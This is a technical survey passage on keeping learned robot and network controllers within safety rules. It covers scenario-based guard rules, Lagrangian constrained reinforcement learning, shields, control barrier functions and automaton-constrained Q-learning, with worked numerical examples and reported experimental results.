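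The reinforcement learning test used a program for making pancake batter. The program had to add blueberries and n dry and n wet mixtures while keeping the batter's thickness within set limits. Two scenarios blocked the blueberries until three-quarters of the mixtures were in and the batter was thin. When the mixtures were added in some orders, the batter was never thin enough after the three-quarters mark, so the blueberries were never added.

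To avoid this, the programmer gave the blueberry scenario a reward of 1 for success and a tiny penalty for each step of waiting. A version of PPO that chooses only among available actions then learned an order that worked. Learning took 15 to 20 seconds for every size from n = 200 to n = 500. An exhaustive search took 123 to 927 seconds but used at most 0.16 GB of memory, compared with 1.79 GB for the learner. The network's inputs were the scenarios' local variables, whose number did not grow with n, so a larger batch did not require a larger network.

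Both methods only had to find one valid order, and training stopped as soon as the learner produced one. This is much easier than choosing correctly after every possible disturbance. If the learner had failed, a valid order might still have existed, whereas an exhaustive search would have shown whether one did.

### What Katz's demonstrations tested

Katz applied guard rules to two existing neural networks, DeepRM, a job scheduler that allocates computing resources to waiting jobs, and Custard, a congestion controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over a network. *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (2021), an extended version of the paper, adds another case study and covers recurrent networks, whose output can depend on earlier inputs. The demonstrations show that programmers can attach scenarios to different kinds of neural network, but they do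 not measure robot safety.

Ashrov and Katz tested the method on a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot. One rule blocked the "forward" action when the distance to an obstacle was below 0.22. The robot collided less often with guard rules than without them. Ashrov and Katz also applied the method to Aurora, another congestion controller.

The robot could still collide even if the Turtlebot rule held at every step, because the rule restricts a command rather than collisions. The robot may hit something else as it turns or reverses. Braking also takes time, so the designer must account for the robot's speed when choosing the distance. A shield instead uses a model to look ahead.

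### Could the rules replace the network?

Katz says guard rules are meant for particular cases in which the network goes wrong. The network still handles everything else, often better than a hand-written system could. Katz is responding to the objection that if engineers add a rule every time the network makes a mistake, the rules may eventually determine most of the robot's actions. It might then be simpler to write the whole controller by hand.

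That reply is convincing as long as the exceptions are few. An engineer can easily write "don't drive forward when an obstacle is close", but rules for steering through a crowded room are much harder to write. If the list of exceptions keeps growing, the network probably needs more training, and each new rule could introduce another deadlock.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) also describes a method for extracting rules from a trained network, which turns its policy into a logic program that people can read, run and edit. On control tasks with four to six continuous dimensions, the program reproduced the network's choices well but earned lower returns than decision trees built with two established methods, CART and VIPER. This shows that the form of the rules can affect returns, even when they imitate the network closely. It doesn't show that such tasks need a neural network, since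 a decision tree is also a set of if-then rules.

Extracted rules can also serve as guard rules. LEGIBLE, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), first finds rules that describe when a policy chooses or avoids an action. It then generalises them using relations that the user specifies. For example, if a robot brakes for obstacles on its left and the user specifies that left and right are symmetrical, the generalised rule makes it brake for obstacles on its right too. When the robot runs, LEGIBLE enforces the actions in the positive rules and blocks those in the negative ones, to find out which rules improve its behaviour. But these rules can only extend what the policy already does in some situations. If the robot never brakes for obstacles on either side, someone still has to write that rule by hand.

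## How can scenario rules be made constraints during training?

A guard rule corrects the network's choices while the robot runs, but the network learns nothing from the corrections. Designers can also run the scenarios during training. An action that the scenarios would block still goes ahead, but it counts against the network, which learns to avoid it. The trained network needs no override and can plan movements that account for the rule, but nothing forces it to follow the rule.

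### A fixed penalty for every blocked action

The simplest way to make a blocked action count is to lower the reward. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, run a scenario program alongside the learner and match each of the learner's actions to an event. If no scenario blocks the event, the learner receives its usual reward R. If one does, the learner receives

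α × R − Δ

where α lies between −1 and 1 and Δ is the penalty.

They tested this on the congestion controller Aurora, which can raise, lower or keep its sending rate. If it keeps raising the rate, it takes capacity from other users of the same link, so a scenario discouraged three increases in a row. With α = 0 and a penalty of 4.5, a blocked increase received a reward of −4.5, no matter how much it helped with the main task.

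The controller trained without the scenario broke the rule 35 to 45 times per 400-step episode, while the one trained with it broke the rule once or twice and earned a similar reward. Training with the scenario took about 40,000 rounds instead of 3,000. The comparison covers only one controller of each kind. The journal version, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023), also tests the method on congestion control rather than on a robot.

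Yerushalmi and colleagues found the value of 4.5 by experiment. The controller did not follow the rule with penalties below 2, and it failed to learn its main task with penalties of 10 or more. These numbers apply only to Aurora's reward. If a designer doubled every reward, the penalty would have to double too. The method also applies the same penalty to slight and serious violations.

The main attraction of scenarios is that a designer can add them one at a time, but each new scenario may require a new search for the right penalties, as Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022).

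### A limit instead of a penalty

Corsi and colleagues' alternative is for the designer to set a limit on violations and for the training algorithm to find the weight. This makes the learning problem a constrained MDP, with one or more cost functions C₁, C₂ and so on, each with a limit d₁, d₂ and so on. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_k(π) is its expected total for cost k, the task is to

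maximise J_R(π), subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

A policy that meets every limit is called feasible.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a corridor it is supposed to keep clear, or a long route around it. On the short route, the robot earns a reward of 10 and breaks the rule once per trip. On the long route, it earns 6 and never breaks the rule. The designer allows an average of 0.3 violations per trip.

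| Policy | Average reward | Violations per trip | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 10 | 1 | no |
| Always the long route | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Short route on 30% of trips, at random | 7.2 | 0.3 | yes |

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a constrained MDP may not. The best policy that satisfies the constraints may have to choose some actions at random.

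No fixed penalty reliably produces the random policy. If the penalty is below 4, the short route is always better, and if it is above 4, the long route is. At exactly 4, the two routes have the same value, so every mixture of them is equally good.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method solves a constrained MDP by giving each cost a weight λ_k, called a Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. It combines the reward and the constraints in one expression:

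L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k × (J_k(π) − d_k)

Training changes the policy to make L larger and the multipliers to make it smaller. Because the limits d_k don't depend on the policy, the policy simply learns from the reward R − Σ λ_k × C_k. At any moment this is a penalty method, with λ_k as the penalty for cost k. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the multipliers:

new λ_k = λ_k + η × (measured cost − d_k), or 0 if that is negative

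Here η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

In the delivery example, let η be 0.1 and let λ start at 0. The robot takes the short route every time and exceeds the limit by 0.7, so λ rises by 0.07 per update. After 58 updates λ is 4.06, and the long route is now better. The robot switches, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.03 per update until the short route is better again. From then on the robot uses the short route in about 30 per cent of updates, and λ stays near the critical penalty of 4, which the designer did not need to know in advance.

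However, the limit holds here only on average over many updates. If training stops while λ is just below 4, the finished robot takes the short route every time. A neural network changes more gradually than this imaginary robot, but it can overshoot in the same way. Roy and colleagues found that multipliers overshot when updated very often from large samples that included the behaviour of older policies, so they used only recent steps and updated less often. *PPO-EAL* (2026), one of the newer attempts to improve the method, combines PPO with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard variant that adds a direct penalty for exceeding the limit.

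Another danger is that a multiplier can grow without bound. Roy and colleagues showed this by requiring a simulated game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept rising for 7.5 million steps. The policy updates grew with it, training broke down and performance collapsed. An achievable rule can have a similar effect if the learner is slow to learn how to obey it.

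### From blocked events to weighted costs

Corsi and colleagues connect scenarios to this method as follows:

1. The scenario program runs alongside the robot in a simulator, and each action triggers a matching event. The events can carry sensor readings, so a rule can depend on what is in front of the robot. In the earlier fixed-penalty method, the scenarios saw only the actions.
2. When the robot takes an action that rule k blocks, cost k increases by 1. The total for an episode is therefore the number of times the robot broke rule k.
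3. PPO trains the policy on the weighted reward minus the weighted costs.
4. The multipliers start at 0, and their learning rate is a tenth of the policy's.
5. The algorithm starts to update the multipliers only when the robot has succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the last 100 episodes.
6. The algorithm scales the raw multipliers so that together they make up at most half of the total weight. The reward gets the rest.

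The formulas for the last step are

λ_k = raw λ_k / (2 × sum of the raw multipliers)

weight of the reward = 1 − sum of the λ_k

For example, suppose the raw multipliers of three rules are 1, 1 and 2. Their sum is 4, so the algorithm divides each by 8:

| | Raw multiplier | Weight | Weight relative to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
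| Reward | – | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column determines which policy is best. Breaking rule 1 counts the same as losing a quarter of a unit of reward.

The 60 per cent threshold lets the robot learn its task before the rules begin to matter, much like the small starting penalty that Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. But the robot breaks the rules freely at first, and if it never gets past 60 per cent, the rules never take effect.

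### What the cap on the rules implies

Because the rules together never outweigh the reward, the penalty for one violation can never exceed one unit of reward. This cap prevents the runaway growth that Roy and colleagues demonstrated, but the algorithm may be unable to enforce a limit that the robot could meet. The delivery robot changes its route only when the penalty for a violation is more than 4, so under the cap it would keep taking the short route no matter how long training lasted.

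If the designer divided all the rewards by 10, the two routes would earn 1 and 0.6. The penalty for a violation would then need to be only 0.4, which the cap allows. The scale of the reward therefore affects whether the robot obeys the rules, much as it does with a fixed penalty. Designers who use the cap should check that any reward the robot could gain by breaking a rule is much less than one unit.

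The rules also share half of the total weight. With ten equally weighted rules, each gets 0.05, so a violation lowers the reward by 0.1. If the robot keeps breaking one rule, that rule's weight rises and the others' weights fall. When the third raw multiplier in the table rises from 2 to 6, the weights of the first two rules halve to 0.0625, even if the robot still breaks them as often as before.

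The paper's formula and text don't quite agree. Read literally, the formula always gives the rules exactly half of the weight. Raw multipliers of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same weights as 1, 1 and 2, so the reward could not gradually regain weight as the robot improved. A single rule would act like a fixed penalty with a relative weight of 1. The text instead describes clipping, which would reduce the multipliers only when their total exceeds a half and leave smaller ones free to adjust. Clipping is the better choice for reuse because it keeps the main advantage of the Lagrangian method.

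### Three rules for a small wheeled robot

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on the Turtlebot3, a wheeled robot that Ashrov and Katz also used for guard rules. The robot had to reach a target without a map. Its network received seven distance readings from a laser scanner, along with the direction and distance of the target, and chose whether to move forward, turn left by 30 degrees or turn right by 30 degrees.

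The reward was 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. At every other step, it was three times the distance the robot had moved closer to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage delay. Some robots trained on this reward reached the target about 95 per cent of the time but moved strangely. They turned back and forth on the spot, turned the long way round, or turned away when the target was straight ahead with nothing in the way. Corsi and colleagues wrote one scenario to prevent each of these behaviours.

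The rule "Avoid back-and-forth rotation" blocks a right turn after a left turn, and vice versa, until the robot moves forward. According to a figure caption in the paper, a left turn blocks another left turn, but in the published code and the diagram it blocks a right turn. The code also keeps earlier blocks in place until the robot moves forward. If the robot turns left and then right, both directions are blocked, so a second right turn counts as another violation even though it continues in the same direction.

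The rule "Avoid turns larger than 180°" counts turns in the same direction. Six 30° turns make 180°, but Corsi and colleagues set the rule's parameter to 7, and the way the code counts adds one more. Read line by line, the code allows eight turns, or 240°, and counts the ninth as a violation. This small difference hardly matters for a rule about wasted time, but it would matter for a rule limiting how far a robot arm may twist its cable.

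"Avoid turning when clear" blocks both turns when the target is straight ahead and the front distance reading shows a clear path.

These rules mainly make the robot more efficient and predictable. None of them covers collisions, which affect training only through the reward of −1. So when Corsi and colleagues call a trained robot safe because it follows the rules, they mean something much narrower than the everyday sense of "safe".

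Treating the rules as costs during training, instead of blocking actions outright, lets the robot break a rule once to turn away from a wall. After eight left turns in a row, the first rule blocks right and the second blocks left, which leaves only "forward". A guard program that enforced both rules would then drive the robot into any wall in front of it.

The first two rules depend on earlier actions, but the network's nine inputs don't include any. A robot that has just turned left can't tell from its inputs that turning right would now break a rule. It can still learn to comply if its responses are consistent, for example by never turning right in any position that a left turn could lead to. In a later version of the study, *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that costs that depend on earlier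 actions may violate the assumptions of an MDP, and leave the problem to future work. One remedy would be to give the network the state of each scenario, as SPECTRL does with the state of its task monitor.

### Results in simulation

Corsi and colleagues trained robots with more than 100 random seeds for each method, which is far more than in most of the experiments described so far. On average, training ended with these results:

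| | Plain PPO | With all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the robot reached the target | 87% | 95% |
| Back-and-forth turns per episode | about 13 | almost none |
| Turns over 180° per episode | about 3 | almost none |
| Turns when the path was clear, per episode | about 17 | almost none |

With only the first rule, the success rate was also about 95 per cent.

The rules raised the success rate, which is surprising because a constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the expert knowledge in the rules led training towards better policies. This is plausible, because rules such as "don't turn when the path is clear" are also good advice for reaching the target. Some robots trained with plain PPO also reached about 95 per cent, so the rules may have made poor training runs less common rather than allowing the robot to do something new.

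The 2025 version compares the Lagrangian method with fixed penalties of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot reached the target about as often as with the Lagrangian method but kept breaking the rules. With a penalty of 1.0, it broke the rules as rarely as with the Lagrangian method but reached the target less often. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty is hard to tune. They tested no values between 0.1 and 1.0, though, and one in that range might have worked well. Their stronger argument is that the Lagrangian method adjusts its multipliers automatically, so nobody has to search for a good penalty.

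In the 2022 paper, Corsi and colleagues also tested the standard Lagrangian version of PPO, which reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate. Their changes therefore seem to matter, but they tested them together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the cap and how much from the delayed start.

### How many networks followed the rules everywhere

A network that rarely breaks a rule in simulation may still break it on untested inputs. Corsi and colleagues therefore also used Marabou, a program that searches for an input that makes a network break a stated property and can prove that no such input exists. They checked 60 networks trained with plain PPO and 60 trained with all three rules. Each check could take up to 36 hours.

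| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved compliant | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-and-forth rotation | plain PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Back-and-forth rotation | with rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Turns over 180° | plain PPO | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Turns over 180° | with rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Turning when clear | plain PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning when clear | with rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

None of the 60 baseline networks provably followed any of the rules, but for each rule, more than half of the networks trained with the rules did.

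Even so, the verifier found that 22 of the 60 constrained networks can turn back and forth in some situation. Such turns had almost disappeared from the simulations, but the verifier considers every input the property covers, including combinations of readings that the robot may rarely or never meet. A violation in the table therefore shows that a bad input exists but does not show how often it occurs. For the networks on which the verifier timed out, it is unknown whether such an input exists.

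The table also counts each rule separately, so the number of networks with proofs for all three rules could be anywhere from 0 to 34 out of 60.

Corsi and colleagues checked only networks with a success rate above 85 per cent, so their results do not cover every network that training produced. Excluding the others makes the comparison fairer, because a robot that always drives forward never breaks any of the rules but is useless.

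The 2022 paper lists the lack of a complete guarantee as a limitation. Its introduction nevertheless says that the method produces policies that "strictly adhere" to the user's constraints, which the table doesn't support. The more cautious 2025 version says that a policy with zero cost is "almost impossible" to obtain, and treats each limit as a budget for violations.

Corsi and colleagues also ran trained networks on a physical Turtlebot3 and report that it behaved much as it had in simulation. They don't state in the main text how many trials they ran or how often the robot broke a rule.

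### Stating how often something may happen

Roy and colleagues had already used constraints to specify behaviour, though for characters in video games and without scenarios. They first measured how quickly hand-tuned penalties become impractical. A simulated character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, in every combination:

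| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | every run met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 runs met both requirements and did well on the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | no run met all three and did well on the task |

A finer search or an experienced engineer might have found good weights for three requirements. But the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each added requirement, and the share of good combinations shrinks.

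Their alternative, direct behaviour specification, uses costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, like the costs that Corsi and colleagues later took from blocked events. The average cost is then the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write the limit as a percentage. In the largest test the limits were:

- not looking at the marker: 10 per cent of steps
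- off the ground: 40 per cent
- in lava: 1 per cent
- above the speed limit: 1 per cent
- below the minimum energy level: 1 per cent

Setting a limit on how often a behaviour occurs is easier than setting one on an arbitrary cost. Roy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train a policy without constraints to find a reasonable limit. A designer can also require the opposite behaviour by swapping 0 and 1. However, a limit of 1 per cent would allow the character two steps in lava in every 200-step run.

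To keep the multipliers from growing without bound, Roy and colleagues scale the weights of the reward and the constraints so that they add up to 1. They use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw value and divides each result by the sum of the results. Unlike Corsi and colleagues, they don't reserve half the total weight for the reward. With five constraints and all raw values at 0, the reward and the constraints each have a weight of one sixth. If one constraint's raw value rises to 5, its weight becomes about 97 per cent, and the reward's falls below 1 per cent. A single constraint can therefore dominate training for as long as the character violates it.

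The character learned to meet each of the five constraints separately while still reaching the goal. But when all five applied at once, it learned to obey them and made no progress on the task, because almost any attempt at progress would have broken one of them.

Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a constraint too, requiring the character to reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. It then learned to meet all the constraints and reach the goal. It learned faster when the weight of the reward could never fall below the weight of this success constraint. The reward gives the character credit for getting closer to the goal, while the success constraint depends only on whether it arrives.

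Both teams thus guard against the rules dominating training at the expense of the task. Corsi and colleagues always reserve half of the weight for the reward, whereas Roy and colleagues give the reward extra weight only while the character succeeds too rarely. The second approach can put more weight on a difficult rule once the robot can do its task, but the designer has to choose a realistic success rate. If no policy can reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes without breaking a rule, a success constraint set at that rate will conflict with the rules throughout training.

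The character also received more information than the Turtlebot3. Its inputs included the time remaining and the share of steps in the current episode on which each behaviour had occurred. These inputs showed, for example, how much of its allowance for lava it had already used.

In a larger game world with buildings, mountains and tunnels, the character met four constraints and reached its goal, although training took up to 50 million steps. All of these tests were simulations. The learning curves for the five-constraint test average five training runs per method.

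### More constraints

Corsi and colleagues tested at most three rules and left larger sets to future work. Scenario programs with dozens of rules, which the guard-rule approach is meant to support, remain untested as training constraints. The closest evidence comes from constraints that engineers wrote without scenarios.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up using 16 constraints and no reward. Twelve required the hip and knee joints of the six legs to end the run in the right position. The other four required the robot to finish with its body level and not to fall over, hit the floor with its body, or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second.

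Without a reward, the robot can gain from breaking one rule only by making progress on another. The goal is itself a constraint, which extends Roy and colleagues' success constraint. The multipliers only determine which constraints matter most at each stage of training. The method suits tasks with a clear end state, such as standing up, better than open-ended tasks, such as walking as fast as possible, because training gives the robot no incentive to improve once it meets all the constraints.

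Three of the constraints set the allowed probability of an event to zero. The multiplier for such a constraint can rise but not fall, because the robot can never do better than zero violations. This keeps pushing the robot to eliminate the behaviour, but it also makes the multiplier more likely to grow out of control if the robot can't avoid the event completely.

Ishihara and colleagues tested the trained policy in simulation from ten starting positions. It reached the upright position, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not. Those rewards covered only the robot's pose and falling over, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could have worked. The policy also succeeded on the physical robot without further training. Twelve of the 16 constraints are compatible versions of the same requirement, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle 16 competing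 rules.

The 2025 version of the Turtlebot3 study lists conflicting rules as a likely problem, because the robot may become too cautious to do its task well. It also mentions rules that change during training and rules that the robot rarely breaks. Rare violations matter most for safety. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 runs, but the robot collides once in 1,000. A batch of 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no collisions, so the algorithm will usually lower the multiplier even though the robot's collision rate is ten times the limit. The occasional collision raises the multiplier by more than it has fallen, but learning is slow and erratic.

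The algorithm also learns about a collision only after it happens, so training on a physical robot would cause the damage that the rule is meant to prevent.

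## Can unsafe actions be ruled out while the robot is still learning?

To learn without collisions, a robot needs something that checks each action before the motors carry it out. A hand-written guard rule can do this, but a rule that looks only at the present state may act too late. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 m

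A rule that blocks "forward" 0.5 m from the wall leaves the robot only half the distance it needs to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. A threshold of 1 m would be enough at 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s the robot needs 4 m, and a threshold of 4 m would keep a slow robot from getting near the wall. The rule therefore has to depend on what the robot can still do after the action.

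### Working backwards from a crash

A shield does this look-ahead in advance. It uses a model to compute the states from which the robot can still satisfy the specification, and allows only actions that lead to those states. Computer scientists had proposed shields for other systems before Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

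In the computation Goodall and colleagues describe, a program first removes every state that violates the specification. It then removes any state where every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

As a small example, take a robot whose speed is a whole number of cells per step, up to 4. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and then it moves that many cells. It crashes if it has to move further than its distance from the wall. The program removes these distances:

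| Speed | First round | Second round | Third round | Shortest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the robot is 5 cells from the wall and moving at speed 4, it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it brakes at every step, it moves 3 cells, then 2, which brings it to the wall, and it crashes on the third step because it still has to move 1 more.

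The shield checks each action against the last column. At speed 3 and 6 cells from the wall, the robot may brake or keep its speed. Accelerating to speed 4 would leave it 2 cells short of the wall, which is too few to stop in, so the shield blocks that action. At the same speed but 5 cells from the wall, the robot may only brake.

Every state that remains after the removal has at least one action that keeps the robot within the remaining states. A shield therefore always leaves at least one action available, whereas two conflicting guard rules can block them all.

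When outcomes are uncertain, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the computation as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and assume that each action leads to the worst outcome the model allows. An action is admissible only if every possible outcome leaves the robot able to keep satisfying the safety constraints.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield makes the learner fill the tank to at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Nobody had to work out these two limits by hand. The model leaves out how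 the water level affects energy use, so the learner has to discover that from experience.

### Learning behind a shield

A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the designer has to decide how to train the learner after a replacement, and Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two options. The learner can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, which teaches it to avoid that action without trying it. Or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned, in which case it may go on proposing unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

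*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with and without shields in two grid worlds, averaging five runs for each setting. In the first, the learner could slip into lava. A shielded learner earned a high reward early and had only a few violations, while an unshielded one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary chased the learner, which never learned to escape without a shield. The shields had adjustable thresholds and could allow some risk, which would explain the remaining violations.

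Some risk may be unavoidable. If the model allows gusts of any strength, the program removes every state and the shield has no actions left to allow. Goodall and colleagues describe shields that work with a risk budget instead. Suppose a robot is allowed at most a 5 per cent chance of ever colliding, and the safest way through a passage has a 3 per cent chance of collision. The shield lets the robot through, and if it comes out in a place with no further risk, 2 percentage points of the budget remain. The shield then blocks a second passage with the same risk.

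These calculations require the probabilities of different outcomes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them during training, by default recomputing the shield every 1,000 episodes and looking 100 steps ahead. It makes pessimistic assumptions where the data leave the probabilities uncertain. But the robot needs experience before the estimates are reliable, so this method cannot guarantee training without violations.

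### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A real robot's distance and speed do not come in whole cells. Control engineers handle continuous motion with a control barrier function h, a number that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every other. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy

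rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is 0 at 0 and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γ × h, with γ a positive constant. While h is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches 0 it has to fall more and more slowly, and at 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. An older condition did not let h fall anywhere, so the robot could never have moved closer to the wall.

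The distance d to the wall does not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the robot's speed, and the robot's command is an acceleration, which does not appear in that expression. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023), which deals with the same difficulty in cars that follow other cars, explains that such a function is not a valid control barrier function because the inequality does not contain the command that the controller chooses.

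The solution is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v² / (2 × 0.5) = d − v²

If u is the acceleration, with negative values for braking, h changes at a rate of −v − 2vu. With γ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ −0.5 + h / (2v)

At 1 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 | 0 |
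| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² |

The robot may speed up at 3 m from the wall, must start braking once it is closer than 2 m, and must brake fully at 1 m, which stops it just at the wall. A larger γ would let it brake later and harder.

A filter that uses this inequality changes the policy's command as little as possible. If the policy outputs 0.3 m/s² at 1.5 m, the filter sends −0.25 m/s² to the motors. When a robot has several motors, the filter finds the closest permitted combination of commands by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

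Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated cruise control. They treated the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal and the distance to the car in front as a hard constraint, so the car slows down behind slower traffic. They also accounted for the car's braking limits, because a barrier function cannot guarantee safety if it assumes more braking than the car can deliver.

### What the guarantees assume

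Shields and barrier functions can both come with a proof that the rule holds from the first training step, however bad the policy is. The proof depends on four assumptions, which the braking robot can illustrate:

- **Correct model.** If a wet floor reduces braking from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s², the robot needs 1.25 m to stop. If it starts to brake at 1 m, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.
- **Bounded disturbance.** If a slope can weaken the brakes by at most 0.1 m/s², the designer can use 0.4 in the calculation and the guarantee holds. No calculation can cover a push of unlimited strength.
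- **Accurate sensing.** At 1 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old is 0.1 m too high. The robot then starts full braking at 0.9 m and hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s.
- **An available safe action.** The robot has to start in a safe state. If a person steps out 0.6 m in front of it, braking comes too late, and the robot can only steer away if it has room.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game between the robot and its environment. They count any environment behavior that the model excludes as a win for the robot, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct.

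### Enforcing deadlines during learning

A filter can also enforce a goal, provided the goal has a deadline. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this to make a robot visit moving targets on time while it learns a different task. Their barrier function measures spare time:

spare time = time left − worst-case distance / guaranteed speed

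Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a charger that is 20 m away and can move at up to 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 m. If its top speed is 1 m/s and the wind can slow it by 0.2 m/s, that takes 40 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to spare. The robot can explore while it has time to spare, but as that time runs out, the filter steers it towards the charger. When the robot has to make several visits in a row, the filter uses the tightest deadline.

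In the first simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement at a rate of 99.56 per cent over the whole of training. The second simulation added two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window and a minimum stay of 10 steps, and the rate was 95.2 per cent. The filter reduced the reward robots earned, because they had to make these visits instead of spending the whole episode on the main task.

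Violations still occurred during training, even though the method is based on a proof. The filter includes a slack variable ε that relaxes the inequality when the robot would have to exceed its top speed to satisfy it. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then late by at most ε/γ time steps, but the theorem does not bound ε. Most of the violations were late arrivals. Arriving slightly late at a charger may be harmless, but relaxing a collision constraint in the same way could cause a collision.

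The simulated robot could also change its velocity instantly, so it had no braking distance. For a robot with momentum or a limited turning rate, the designer would need a more cautious estimate of the travel time.

### Learning which actions are safe

If the designer has no model, the robot can try to learn which actions are safe. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains two neural networks for this. One estimates the future reward of each action. The other estimates the lowest safety score the robot will reach after taking it, where a negative score means a violation. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated safety score is above 0. If there are none, it chooses the action with the highest estimated safety score.

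The ACQL method translates a temporal-logic formula into an automaton and reads the current goals and safety condition from the automaton's state. This lets a rule expire. If the task is "avoid region O until you have visited q", the robot may enter O after visiting q.

Using the lowest score gave a success rate of 75.4 per cent on tasks with safety rules. Using a total of expected costs, as in Lagrangian training, gave 4.6 per cent, even with the best of the four limits the researchers tried. With the lowest score, the robot only has to classify whether an action will lead to a violation, which is easier than predicting how many violations will follow.

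In the main simulations, ACQL had these success rates on tasks with a forbidden region:

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid the region | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid the region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Keep visiting two goals and always avoid the region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Two earlier methods, one that penalised violations and one that ended the run after a violation, never exceeded 15 per cent success on these tasks. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The runs behind the 60 per cent figure varied widely, and its reported standard deviation matches three that always succeeded and two that never did.

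This method learns which actions are safe but does not prove that they are. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge to the correct values, but only for finite numbers of states and actions and unlimited training. The proof also requires a discount factor that approaches 1, while in the experiments it rose from 0.80 to only 0.98. The lower discount factor limits how far ahead the robot can detect danger. Suppose the safety score is 1 until an unavoidable violation, when it drops to −1. The estimate k steps before the violation is then 1 − 2 × 0.98^k. This is above 0 if the violation is 35 or more steps away, so the policy would treat the action that led there as safe.

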